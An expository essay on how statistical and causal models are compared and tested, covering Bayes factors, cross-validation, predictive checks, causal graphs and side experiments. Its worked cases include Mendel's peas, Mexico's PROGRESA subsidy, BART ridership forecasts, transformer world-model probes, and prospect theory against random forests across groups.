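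The mixture is harmless for predicting the next toss, and Vehtari and colleagues recommend it for prediction. But a scientist who read the weights as evidence about the coin would discard the only sensible account of it. Gronau and Wagenmakers argue that psychologists usually want to know which theory is right and use prediction as a means of finding out. Anyone who wants to interpret a structured model has the same aim. For Wolf's die, cross-validation would give nearly the same score to the best model and the five-parameter one, although only one of them describes a physical object.

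Cross-validation is more suitable when every candidate model is known to be a simplification and the goal is to find the best approximation. *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, a study of models used to reconstruct evolutionary trees, found Bayes factors inadequate for this task and leave-one-out cross-validation the best choice. However, the model that predicts best may still give a wrong estimate of the quantity of interest. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) compares models that estimate the quality of a language model's answers when few users leave feedback. The simplest model sometimes had the best leave-one-out score but still estimated the quality incorrectly.

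### How certain is the winner?

A cross-validation score is an estimate, and another sample might reverse the ranking of two models. To judge this, analysts take the difference dᵢ between the models' log scores on each observation. The total difference is the sum of the dᵢ, and its usual standard error is √n times their standard deviation. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, found that this standard error can seriously misstate the uncertainty when the models make similar predictions, when the data contain outliers that neither model allows for, or when there are few observations. If the predictions are similar, more data may not solve the problem.

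One of the real cases in Vehtari (2025), *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*, uses data on 17 primate species to examine the idea that larger-brained species produce richer milk. Neither the share of the brain that is neocortex nor the mother's body mass improved the predictions on its own. A model with both scored 4.0 units better than a model with neither, with a standard error of 2.4, which implies a 95% chance that it really predicts better. Because there were so few species, Vehtari doubled the standard error as a precaution, which lowers that chance to about 80%. The result would fail the rule in *Hierarchical Bayesian Regression for experimental psychology*, which requires a difference of more than four units and more than twice its standard error.

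Another case used the reaction times of 18 people who slept three hours a night for a week. Vehtari compared a model in which everyone slows down at the same rate with one in which each person has their own rate. Both assumed normally distributed noise, and the second was 13 units better, with a standard error of 9.8. But two reaction times were outliers that were very unlikely under normal noise. When he switched both models to a distribution that allows for outliers, the difference rose to 45 and the standard error fell to 8.6. The assumption of normal noise had obscured the evidence that people slow down at different rates.

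### Simulating data from the fitted model

Vehtari found those outliers by checking each model's predictions against the data, which an analyst can do with only one model. A common version is the posterior predictive check. The analyst draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a data set the same size as the real one, and calculates some feature of it. The analyst repeats this many times and sees where the real data's value for that feature falls among the simulated values. The posterior predictive p-value is the share of simulations with a value at least as extreme as the real one.

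Suppose 100 tosses give 50 heads, but the heads come in such long streaks that the result changes from one toss to the next only 30 times. Both coin models assume that the tosses are independent, so the order of the results does not affect the comparison, and the marginal likelihoods still favour the fair coin 8 to 1. However, when 100 tosses are simulated repeatedly from the fitted unknown-bias model, roughly 95% of the simulations have between 39 and 59 changes, and hardly any have as few as 30. The fair model fails in the same way. This shows that both models are wrong to assume independence, and suggests a model where each toss depends on the previous one.

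A common objection is that the check is too easy to pass because it uses the same data twice, first to fit the parameters and then to judge simulations from them. If the coin lands heads 70 times and the analyst checks the number of heads, the posterior centres on about 0.7 and about half the simulations have 70 heads or more. The unknown-bias model would pass that check after almost any result. The effect is milder for other features, but their p-values still tend to fall near the middle of the range too often, so a value of 0.2 may be more worrying than it looks.

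One remedy is to fit the model to some of the data and check it on the rest. Bayarri and Castellanos proposed a different p-value, intended to reject true models at a fixed rate and false ones often. Gelman (2008), in *Comment*, thought their checks were good ideas but disagreed with the aim. He assumes the model is wrong and uses checks to find where it differs from the data. On this view, a conservative p-value does less harm because nobody uses it to declare the model true. It is still a problem for an analyst who stops after the model passes a check on one feature, because the result depends heavily on whether the fitting already made the model match that feature.

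### Testing for missing arrows

A causal graph has implications that an analyst can test one at a time. In Pearl's sprinkler network, the season affects both the sprinkler and the rain, and no arrow connects those two directly. The sprinkler and the rain should therefore be related over the whole year but independent within each season, a property called conditional independence.

Suppose half the days are in summer and half in winter. In summer the sprinkler runs on 80% of days and it rains on 10%. In winter those figures are 10% and 60%. If the graph is right, it rains on 16% of days with the sprinkler on and 51% of days with it off, but the difference disappears within each season. If it instead rains on 2% of summer days with the sprinkler on and 42% with it off, the graph can't be right. Perhaps someone turns the sprinkler off when it rains. A regression of slipperiness on the other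 four variables might never reveal this link between sprinkler and rain, because it doesn't model how those four are related.

Several graphs can pass every such test. Take only rain, wet pavement and slipperiness. If rain causes wetness and wetness causes slipperiness, rain and slipperiness are independent once the wetness is known. The same holds if both arrows point the other way, or if wetness causes both of the others. The algebra is short:

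p(rain) · p(wet | rain) · p(slippery | wet) = p(wet) · p(rain | wet) · p(slippery | wet).

Suppose a graph has rain causing wetness and wetness causing slipperiness. Reversing both arrows, or making wetness the cause of both rain and slipperiness, gives a graph that can produce exactly the same distributions. More observations therefore can't distinguish the three graphs, and neither can the marginal likelihood if the analyst gives them matching priors. An independence test can rule out a graph in which rain and slipperiness both cause wetness, because that graph makes rain and slipperiness independent when wetness is unknown but usually dependent once it is known.

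For the full network, the tests fix the directions of the three arrows into and out of "wet", but they leave three possible combinations for the two arrows at "season". The season may cause both the sprinkler and the rain, or the sprinkler may cause the season and the season the rain, or the rain may cause the season and the season the sprinkler. People reject the last two because they know from outside the records that sprinklers and rain don't cause the seasons.

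The tests also rest on assumptions. If nobody recorded the season, the sprinkler and the rain would look directly connected. Two real effects can also cancel. If a drug lowers blood pressure directly but raises it equally by causing weight gain, the analyst may wrongly remove an arrow. In a small sample, failing to detect dependence is only weak evidence of independence.

### Priors, and comparisons in which every model is wrong

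The coin results depend on the second model's assumption that every bias is equally likely, but hardly anyone believes that a coin from their pocket might land heads 5% of the time. If that model instead spreads its prior evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, 50 heads favour the fair coin by only 1.7 to 1, down from 8 to 1. With the same change, 60 heads favour a biased coin by 2.3 to 1, when the odds were about even before.

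The same applies to Wolf's die. Its five-parameter model treated every combination of face probabilities as equally likely, including dice that almost always land on four. A bell-shaped prior (a Dirichlet distribution with all six parameters set to 100) typically keeps each face's probability within about 1.5 percentage points of one sixth. With this prior, the model's marginal likelihood rises to about 10⁻¹⁶, and the best physical model's lead falls from 6,000:1 to about 2:1. Giving the physical model a matching prior brings the lead back up to about 10:1. The die is certainly not fair on any reasonable prior, but the case for Jaynes's explanation over a general bias is much weaker than it appears from the table, which makes the caliper measurement more valuable.

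*Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) points out that different priors express different hypotheses, and recommends recalculating the Bayes factor for a range of priors, which can be very slow for complex models. Gronau and Wagenmakers welcome the Bayes factor's dependence on the prior, because a psychologist can use the prior to state what a theory implies about its parameters. This works when the theory implies something definite. When researchers choose a flat prior for convenience, the Bayes factor partly reflects a choice that nobody meant as a hypothesis.

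A comparison also ranks only the models that someone has proposed. As the data grow, the Bayes factor usually favours the candidate closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, but that candidate may still be far off, as both coin models were for the streaky tosses. Vehtari and colleagues complained that in such cases the marginal likelihood "will always confidently select the wrong model". Gronau and Wagenmakers replied that the probabilities only rank the candidates against each other, and that researchers who find them all poor should build better ones. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but researchers need a check other than the ranking to find out that all the candidates are poor.

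The psychologist Danielle Navarro thought that both sides gave statistics too large a role. In *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, she imagines a law that holds in every case but one. A model with θ = 1 gives a single failure zero probability, while a model with a uniform prior on θ gives a particular sequence of n − 1 successes and one failure a probability of 1/(n(n + 1)). The Bayes factor against the law is therefore infinite, even after a million successes, although she thinks any practical scientist would consider the law nearly right. Gronau and Wagenmakers answered that one black swan does refute "all swans are white", and that people who keep the law have "almost all" in mind. An analyst can express "almost all" as a third model, with a prior proportional to θ⁹⁹⁹, which gives a sequence of 999 successes and one failure about 250 times the probability that the uniform prior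 does. Navarro called her example silly and said that it shows little about whether Bayes factors are useful in practice.

Her main criticism is that statisticians usually define generalisation as predicting more data from the same process, while scientists want theories to hold in experiments that nobody has run. Her example is the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning. If a bell and a light have each come to signal one food pellet, the model implies that presenting them together with a single pellet will weaken the response to each. Psychologists admire the model more for predicting effects like this one than for fitting earlier results.

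She also describes a failure of her own, from a study in which she and a colleague asked people to rate the similarity of nine items, which came in three shapes and three colours. They used the best statistical criterion they could find to select a representation, which had four dimensions, two for shape and two for colour. It worked very badly as a model of how people sort the same items into categories, because people can attend to whether something is a circle, and no single dimension corresponded to that. The sorting task needed six yes–no features, one for each shape and colour. In later work she largely ignored the numerical fit and asked whether a model reproduced the main patterns in people's answers under most settings of its parameters.

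Several years earlier, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argued in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that comparing models isn't enough. They objected to the idea that science consists of updating the probabilities of a fixed set of models. They thought this idea had encouraged researchers to fit and compare models without checking them, and that some theorists had actively discouraged checking. In their view, good Bayesian work is more like proposing a hypothesis, deducing its consequences and trying to refute it. The analyst derives the consequences from the model and revises the model if a check fails. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) links this view to Karl Popper's and notes that Gelman considers it underdeveloped.

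Model checking addresses Navarro's complaint that every candidate may be wrong, because a model can fail a check even when it has no rival. It helps less with her point about new experiments. The four-dimensional representation described the similarity ratings adequately, so simulating more ratings from it would probably not have revealed the problem, which she found only when she gave people a different task.

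## How is structure tested against information from outside the data?

In the nineteenth century Gregor Mendel crossed pea plants that always had wrinkled green seeds with plants that always had round yellow ones. The offspring were all round and yellow. When he crossed these with one another, the next generation had about nine round yellow seeds for every three round green, three wrinkled yellow and one wrinkled green. Mendel proposed that each plant carries two hereditary factors for shape and two for colour, and passes on one of each pair at random. A seed is wrinkled only if both its shape factors are for wrinkled, and green only if both its colour factors are for green.

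McCormick (2026), in *Position*, compares this model with a deliberately crude rival that uses two weighted coins to determine each seed's traits. One coin makes the seed round three quarters of the time, and the other makes it yellow three quarters of the time. The rival also gives probabilities of 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16. Both models give any set of counts the same probability, so the marginal likelihood, cross-validation and posterior predictive checks can't distinguish them, however many seeds someone counts.

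A different cross can distinguish Mendel's rule from the coins. If a first-generation plant is crossed with a wrinkled green one, Mendel's rule predicts equal shares of the four kinds of seed, while the coins still predict 9/16 round and yellow. Twenty seeds, five of each kind, would favour Mendel's rule by about 315 to 1.

McCormick uses the term "mechanistic query" for a question about the process behind the data, such as what would happen under an intervention. The query is identified if every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions implies the same answer. If two compatible mechanisms imply different answers, more data of the same kind can't show which answer is right. Both mechanisms produce any given dataset with the same probability, so a method of analysis is just as likely to return a particular answer under one as under the other. A method that is right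 80% of the time under one mechanism is therefore right at most 20% of the time under the other.

### Measuring a part, changing a part, or looking elsewhere

The simplest side information comes from examining a part directly, for example by opening the gearbox or measuring Wolf's die with calipers. A modern geneticist could sequence the peas' DNA and look for the factors.

Mendel couldn't see the factors, so he relied on experiments. His new cross changed one parent but kept the same rule of inheritance. An experiment like this tests how the parts work together, but a failed prediction may not show which part is wrong.

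Researchers can also test whether the same parts correctly predict a different outcome. Objects dropped near the ground accelerate at 9.81 metres per second per second. The Moon is 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as these objects are. If gravity weakens with the square of distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 9.81/60², or 0.0027 metres per second per second. Calculating the acceleration from the size and duration of the Moon's orbit gives the same figure.

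### Rejecting a model before fitting it

Expert knowledge can provide evidence against a model before anyone fits it to data. In a prior predictive check, the analyst draws parameter values from the prior, simulates data from them, and asks someone who knows the subject whether such data could occur.

A model of how many commuters will use a new railway might set the share who ride to 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the railway's utility minus that of driving. An analyst who wants to assume little might give the gap a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. In about 65% of simulated cities, fewer than 1% or more than 99% of commuters then take the train, which no transport planner would believe. With a standard deviation of 1.5, only about 0.2% of cities are that extreme, and the share is between 5% and 95% in 95% of cities.

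The planner can object to the structure as well as the prior, for instance if the simulations show higher fares attracting more passengers. Ransom calls fitting the data a low bar for a structural model and says the results should also make sense. He would doubt a model with an upward-sloping demand curve, or one in which people prefer lower incomes. He applies this test to fitted results, but an analyst can apply it to simulations before fitting the model.

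A prior predictive check can reject a model more easily than it can support one. Mendel's factors and the weighted coins simulate the same seed counts, so an expert who saw only those counts would accept both models. The expert's knowledge also has to come from a source other than the data to be fitted, or the analyst counts the same evidence twice.

### A school subsidy in Mexico

Economists have run some demanding tests of structured models, because governments often introduce policies that nobody has tried before. In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school at least 85% of the time. Payments averaged about US$55 a month, or a quarter of family income, and most of the money was for schooling. For the evaluation, 320 villages chosen at random received the programme and 186 served as controls.

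Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, fitted a model only to families who had received no payments, namely those in the control villages and those in the other villages before the programme started. In the model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and which of their children will go to school, work or stay at home, taking into account how each choice will affect the rest of their lives.

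No family in the data had received a subsidy, but children who attended school were already giving up wages. In a simplified version of the choice, the parents' income is y, the child could earn a wage w, and the subsidy for attending school is s. With the subsidy, the family has y + s to spend if the child goes to school and y + w if the child works. An unsubsidised family with income y + s and a child who could earn w − s has the same two options, because (y + s) + (w − s) = y + w. Wages differ between children and between villages, so some families already face the choice that the subsidy would create for others.

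This reasoning assumes that parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of a child's wages. Todd and Wolpin note that a rival model by Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago drops the assumption, but that model was fitted with data from families who had received the payments.

The model fitted its own data fairly well. It predicted that school attendance would fall by 11.8% for boys and 9.4% for girls between the ages of 11 and 12, when children finish primary school. The actual falls were 9.2% for boys and 7.3% for girls. It overestimated the average wages of working boys by about 10% and of working girls by about 28%. Todd and Wolpin consider this kind of fit useful evidence, but usually not compelling, because researchers often revise a model until it fits.

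They then added the subsidy to the families' budgets in the model, worked out what the families would do, and compared the predicted effects with those in the experiment. They report that the predictions were close to the experimental results. Wolpin and Todd (2006) reached the same conclusion in the published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*.

This is good evidence for the model's account of how money affects school attendance. Todd and Wolpin also used the model to predict the effects of doubling the subsidy, replacing it with a bonus for finishing junior secondary school, or paying families without requiring attendance. They predicted how many children couples would have if the programme lasted throughout their marriages. The experiment supports these predictions less directly, and it was too short to test the one about family size.

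### A railway that had not opened

The economist Daniel McFadden made an earlier forecast of this kind. As he recalls in Access Magazine, his team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973, while San Francisco's BART railway was still under construction. Planners then mostly used gravity models, which predict the traffic between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them. McFadden thought these were too coarse to predict the effect of a new kind of transport, so he modelled each person's choice instead.

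His multinomial logit model extends the formula in the drinks example to any number of options. Each option's probability is proportional to exp(V), where V is its average utility, calculated from attributes such as cost, travel time and waiting time. The analyst estimates the weights on these attributes from choices between existing options, then adds a railway by entering its expected fare and times. If V is 0 for driving and −2 for the bus, 88% of people drive and 12% take the bus. If a train with V = −2.5 is added, about 7% take it.

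McFadden's team forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, and in 1975 it carried 6.2%. The official forecast had been about 15%, based loosely on gravity models with, in McFadden's words, "a dollop of BART boosterism". According to another article in Access Magazine, BART's initial forecast for 1975 was 258,500 riders, and the actual number was 131,400.

The closeness of 6.3% to 6.2% was partly luck. In a random sample of 1,000 commuters, chance alone would typically move a share of this size by about 0.8 percentage points. McFadden also says his team was partly right for the wrong reasons. They overestimated how far people would walk to a station, and so underestimated the importance of getting there by car or bus. They also overestimated how many people would still use buses once BART opened.

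The model's forecast was therefore accurate for the total but not for some of its parts. These two errors push the forecast for BART in opposite directions and may have partly cancelled. The logit formula itself is one possible cause of the bus error. In the example above, the formula implies that the train takes the same fraction of passengers from cars as from buses. If a train appeals mainly to people who already use public transport, the formula will overestimate how many of them stay on the bus.

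Other structured models have done worse than simpler ones on some outcomes. Todd and Wolpin describe a model of occupational choice that Keane and Wolpin fitted to men aged 16 to 26 and then used to predict occupations between the ages of 27 and 44. It predicted white-collar employment better than a non-structural model did, but blue-collar employment worse. Keane and Wolpin also tried a version in which the men ignored the future, but its forecasts were not credible.

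### When the evidence leaves a range of answers

Sometimes the evidence rules out many answers but leaves more than one. McCormick calls a query partially identified when the compatible mechanisms give a limited set of answers, such as a range.

The sales tax from the supply and demand example shows how more evidence can narrow a range. A tax of t raises the price that buyers pay by td/(b + d), where b is the slope of demand and d the slope of supply. If an economist knows only the usual price and quantity, and assumes that both slopes are positive, a tax of £1 per tonne could raise the price by anything between nothing and £1.

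Now a frost damages the crop without affecting what buyers want. The price rises by £2 and sales fall by 6 tonnes, so b = 3. The increase is then £d/(3 + d). Knowing b alone does not narrow the range, which still runs from nothing to £1, because d could be tiny or huge. But if growers know that they would supply between one and three more tonnes for each extra pound, the range shrinks to between 25p and 50p. If a later rise in demand shows that d = 2, the increase is 40p.

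Each step also relies on an assumption. If the frost kept shoppers at home, it changed demand as well as supply, and the estimate of b is wrong. Canen and Ramsay (2023) emphasise in *Quantifying Theory in Politics* that identification is always relative to a model. Their example is a regression of a party's vote share on a district feature such as average education. Researchers have read its coefficient as the slope of the best-fitting line, as the preferences of educated voters and as the effect of a policy that increases education. The number is the same in each case, and only the assumptions behind the regression can justify one reading over another.

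McCormick wants researchers who claim to have found a mechanism to state their assumptions, report what the evidence leaves open, and name at least one test that could prove them wrong. Choosing the simplest mechanism counts as an assumption too. McCormick is particularly worried about large language models, which can turn several incompatible explanations into one fluent story, though how often they do so is still an empirical question. McCormick accepts the objection that a lot of useful science proceeds without full identification, and asks only that researchers describe partial evidence as partial.

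### Testing a black-box learner

A black-box learner comes with no list of parts to check, so researchers must propose a structure and test whether the learner behaves as if it had learned that structure.

McCormick's pea example includes a small test of this sort. McCormick trained 60 copies of a neural network, differing only in their random starting points, to predict a seed's type from its parents' appearance. The training data included only crosses between first-generation plants. McCormick then tested the networks on a cross between a round yellow plant and a wrinkled green one, where Mendel's rule for the testcross gives each type a probability of 0.25. The best networks gave similar answers. Each one's four probabilities differed from the group's mean by a total of 0.095 on average.

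That mean put nearly half the probability on round yellow seeds, so by the same measure it was almost 0.5 away from the right answer. Agreement between the networks was therefore poor evidence that they had found the rule. When the training data included several labelled kinds of cross, the disagreement fell to 0.029 and the mean moved close to the right answer, which is unsurprising because those networks had seen examples of the cross they were tested on.

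Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when many fit a small amount of data. The researchers train a network, give it a small new task that depends only on the proposed structure, and see how it generalises from the task's examples to new cases.

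One of the test cases is a walker on a line with five positions. The network reads sequences of moves and learns to predict the next one. The researchers then randomly label each position 0 or 1, train the network further on a few labelled sequences, and ask it to label others. They repeat this with many random labellings. If the network keeps track of position, two sequences that end in the same place should get the same label every time, and sequences that end in different places should often get different labels. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, always made a legal move its top prediction, but it scored 0.48 for the first property and 0.68 for the second, where 1 is perfect.

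In the board game Othello, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained one network to reconstruct the board, it often produced the wrong board, but one with the right set of legal moves. Its original training had only required it to predict moves.

In the main experiment, the researchers simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position, which it did almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further on 100 small tasks whose answers depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities that determine motion in Newton's theory. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

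They also trained it to predict the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. They supplied 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. Then they trained it on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, one of which was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

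That comparison may be unfair, because a planet's mass has very little effect on its orbit, and the simulation left out the pull of planets on one another. A planet moves its sun slightly, but Jupiter moves ours by only about 0.005 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and the network's coordinates were rounded to steps of about 0.014. A physicist given the same positions could not work out the planet's mass either. This lack of information about mass could explain errors in the size of the force, but not why three of the five formulas leave out distance altogether.

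Another objection is that a network might contain knowledge that a little further training fails to bring out. Vafa and colleagues tested behaviour because methods for reading a network's internals have their own problems. They found that Othello networks with better probe scores also did better on new tasks about the board, so the probe measures something useful, even if a low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent. The probe also requires researchers to know the true structure already, which limits it to subjects such as games and simple physics.

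Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work by Lemos and others, who built Newton's laws of motion into a neural network and recovered the law of gravity from orbits, so the result doesn't show that neural networks can't learn gravity. *From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 follow-up, compares the transformer to Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits without the forces behind them. It examines why the transformer failed, and its subtitle, "Inductive Biases Guide Learned World Models in Transformers", points to the assumptions built into the network.

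### When the side information is wrong

A side measurement has errors of its own. Suppose a model of Wolf's die implies that one axis is 0.2 mm longer than the others, and calipers show exactly that difference. The reading favours the model over an even die by about 7 to 1 if the standard error of the measurement is 0.1 mm, but by only 1.6 to 1 if it is 0.2 mm.

Allowing for errors can also protect a model from contrary evidence. In Todd and Wolpin's model, chance affects the wages of all the children in a family equally, so two working children of the same age and sex should earn the same amount. When such children's reported wages differed, the model on its own gave the data zero probability. Todd and Wolpin therefore assumed that families reported wages with error. That is reasonable for survey data, but it also makes unequal wages count less against the model.

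Experiments can be misleading too. If families in PROGRESA's control villages had expected to join the programme later, they might have changed their plans and distorted the comparison between villages. Todd and Wolpin looked for signs of this by checking whether their model fitted the data from 1997, before the programme began, better than the data from 1998. It fitted both years about equally well.

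Expert knowledge can do more lasting damage, because experts may use a false theory to decide which models to consider. McCormick's example is miasma, the theory that bad air causes disease. Smells, damp and nearby sewers did predict outbreaks, and reformers who cleaned up cities because of the theory often improved people's health. The theory remained popular even as evidence for germs accumulated. A doctor who believed it could have run a prior predictive check on a model in which cholera spread through water, seen simulated outbreaks in streets with clean-smelling air, and rejected the model. Separating the effects of dirty water from those of bad smells required comparing people with different water supplies and, later, isolating germs in laboratories.

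## Which kind of model predicts better in new conditions?

Most comparisons of predictive accuracy use test cases from the same source as the training data, but people often need predictions for new conditions. For example, an insurer may know what one group of customers will pay for certain policies, but need to predict what another group will pay for different ones.

### New inputs and new relationships

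The joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y is a product of two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

The first factor gives the frequency of each input, and the second describes how outcomes depend on inputs. In a covariate shift, only p(x) changes. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, use the term "model shift" for a change in p(y | x) alone. Suppose a firm has asked people in Illinois how much they would pay for some lotteries. If it offers the same people different lotteries, that is a covariate shift. If it offers the same lotteries in California, where people may be more cautious, that is a model shift. Many real changes combine the two. (Optimising against a model also changes its inputs, but that raises problems of its own.)

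A structured model handles new inputs by applying the same formula and parameters to them. If α = 0.5 describes people's choices about $10 prizes, the power-utility formula also gives a prediction for $1,000 prizes. A random forest trained on small prizes will predict that people value a $1,000 prize much like the largest prize in its training data. But the formula helps only if it is right. If people become more cautious as the stakes rise, α = 0.5 will be too high for the $1,000 prize. A flexible learner may not need a formula if the training data already cover the new inputs well.

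When the relationship itself changes, the old data can't show how, but a structured model may still reduce the amount of new data needed. If Californians value an even chance of $100 at $20, then α is 0.43 for them, and the model predicts that they will value a 90% chance of $100 at $78. A forest would have to learn the new values from many more lotteries. The structured model's prediction fails if Californians also differ in another way, such as how they perceive small probabilities.

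A structured model can sometimes represent a new relationship as a change in its inputs. Todd and Wolpin's model, for example, represented the Mexican school subsidy as a change in a family's income and a child's wage.

### Prospect theory against a random forest

Andrews and colleagues tested how well economic models and black-box learners predict in new groups of people. Both predicted a person's certainty equivalent for a lottery that pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise. The certainty equivalent is the certain sum the person would accept in place of the lottery.

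One of the economic models was expected utility. For gains it is the same as the power-utility formula, with α written as 1 − η, and it uses a mirror-image curve for losses. The other was cumulative prospect theory, which also allows people to misjudge probabilities. It values a lottery at

w(p)v(z₁) + (1 − w(p))v(z₂),

where v(z) = z^α for gains and −(−z)^β for losses, and

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

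The certainty equivalent is the amount of money whose value v equals that total. When γ is below 1, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Raising δ increases the weight on z₁ at every probability.

With α = 0.8, δ = 1 and γ = 0.6, prospect theory values a 10% chance of $100, and otherwise nothing, at about $14. Here p^γ is 0.251 and (1 − p)^γ is 0.939, so w(p) is 0.251/1.190, or 0.211, and the certainty equivalent is 100 × 0.211^(1/0.8). Expected utility with the same α uses the true probability and gives 100 × 0.1^(1/0.8), or $5.62. For a 90% chance of $100, prospect theory gives $74 and expected utility gives $88. So prospect theory can describe someone who pays more than the average payout for an unlikely win but much less than the average payout for a very likely one, which expected utility can't do with a single α.

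The black-box learners were a random forest and a kernel regression, which predicts from the training lotteries most similar to the new one. Andrews and colleagues kept the default settings for both because tuning them on the training group worsened predictions for other groups.

The data came from 44 groups of people in 14 published papers. One paper supplied 30 of the groups, each from a different country. Each group gave between 72 and 8,906 answers, about 2,750 on average. The researchers converted all prizes to dollars, so the root-mean-square errors are also in dollars.

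Within a single group, the black boxes predicted slightly better. In tenfold cross-validation, both black boxes beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, the error was 1.06 times the forest's for prospect theory and 1.21 times for expected utility.

They then trained each method on one whole group and tested it on another. With 44 groups there are 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to do this. The ranges below run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results.

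| Method | Error within a group, relative to the forest | Error in a new group | Error in a new group, relative to refitting there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | $2.56 to $16.41 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 1.06 | $2.46 to $15.99 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 1 | $2.71 to $31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | About 1 | $2.75 to $33.62 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

The black boxes' upper limits are about twice those of the economic models. Refitting to the new group also matters much less for the economic models, especially expected utility, which had the largest error within groups. The last column may slightly exaggerate the black boxes' decline, because it measures the refitted model's error on the data used to refit it, which makes flexible methods look more accurate than they are.

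The forest still did better than prospect theory in about 35% of the 1,892 cases, and their errors were usually similar. But prospect theory was rarely much worse, while the forest's error was sometimes several times as large as prospect theory's, and in one case 32.8 times as large. Structure therefore helped mainly by preventing some of the occasional large failures. The largest error was over $42,000 for each black box and about $20,000 or more for every economic model.

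### What the intervals guarantee

These ranges are also forecast intervals for the error in a group that nobody has studied yet. Suppose the new group is a 45th draw from the same source as the other 44. Each of the 45 was equally likely to be the unseen one, so the error in the new group behaves like the error for a training group and a test group picked at random from all 45. The probability that such a pair leaves out the unseen group is 43/45. The range covers 90% of the pairs that leave it out, so it contains the new error with probability at least 0.9 × 43/45, or 86%.

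This argument assumes nothing about how the groups differ, except that the new one isn't special. That assumption could easily be false, because researchers may choose convenient places for their experiments, and 30 of these 44 groups came from one paper. When Andrews and colleagues treated each paper as a single group, the black boxes still transferred worse.

They also considered a target that differs systematically from the training groups, which they represented by giving some of the observed groups more weight than others when calculating the percentiles. Whatever the weights, prospect theory's error was no larger than the forest's at the 95.4th percentile and above. This is a strong result about large errors, but the analysis uses the observed groups as stand-ins, so it can't cover a target unlike any of them.

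### New people or new lotteries?

Overfitting could explain the black boxes' large errors. A forest might learn that people in one group avoid prizes containing a certain digit, which would improve its predictions for that group and worsen them for others. Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation using data from the 30-country paper, in which almost every group had valued the same 28 lotteries.

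When the models were trained on one country and tested on another, the ranges of dollar errors were indistinguishable across the methods. If overfitting to the people in a group were the main problem, the black boxes should have done worse here too. They could do well because their training data already included every lottery, so they only had to reproduce roughly what people had said about each one.

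The researchers then regrouped the same data, using the 24 lotteries that all 30 countries shared. They pooled everyone's answers to each lottery, trained the models on one lottery and tested them on another. The economic models did much better, by a wider margin than in the main comparison. This test puts a forest at a severe disadvantage, because it can only predict a constant after training on a single lottery. But the economic models also stayed ahead when the training data contained three or five lotteries.

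In an example adapted from theirs, people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree trained on this alone predicts $3 for every lottery, while expected utility fits the same value with α = 0.58. If another group values the same lottery at $4, both methods are wrong by $1. But suppose people value a new lottery, which pays $20 with probability 10% and $10 otherwise, at $11. Expected utility predicts $10.87, while the tree still predicts $3, even though the lottery always pays at least $10.

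As a further check, Andrews and colleagues tried to predict the ratio of the forest's error to prospect theory's from facts about the lotteries, such as the average and spread of the prizes, without using people's answers. The best constant prediction had a mean squared error of 2.57, and a random forest using these facts reduced this to 0.76. So the kinds of lottery in the two groups explain much of the variation in the black boxes' disadvantage.

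The most useful single fact was whether the larger prize varied in the training lotteries. In three groups it didn't. When one of these supplied the training data, the forest's error averaged 5.47 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.43 times otherwise. The three groups account for 7% of the training and test pairs but about 43% of the forest's average excess error. A forest can't learn how people respond to changes in the larger prize from data in which it never changes, however many people answer. Prospect theory has a built-in assumption about this response, which worked fairly well here.

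### How far the lottery result extends

Prospect theory's advantage doesn't seem to come from being a rigid model. Liang describes a measure of restrictiveness based on how badly a model fits randomly generated relationships between lotteries and certainty equivalents. A score of 0 means the model can fit anything, and 1 means it does no better than a crude baseline. Prospect theory scored only 0.28 on lotteries with two prizes, so its good fit to such lotteries within a group is weak evidence that it describes how people think. Good predictions for lotteries outside the training data are better evidence, because they depend on the formula where data are missing.

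Andrews and colleagues also tried training on three groups at once. The economic models still predicted better, but the gap narrowed, and the range of the forest's errors shrank considerably. More training groups usually include more kinds of lottery, so fewer of the test lotteries are of a new kind. The study included no pretrained network, such as a large language model, so it provides little evidence about learners trained on far more varied data.

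Some evidence from policy points in the same direction. Liang cites Gechter and colleagues (2019), who found that structural models gave better recommendations than black boxes for cash-transfer programmes in new places. But she thinks researchers need to study more problems before generalising. Wu, who worked on the lottery study, calls its evidence "suggestive" in a dissertation, *Computational Methods in Economics* (2026).

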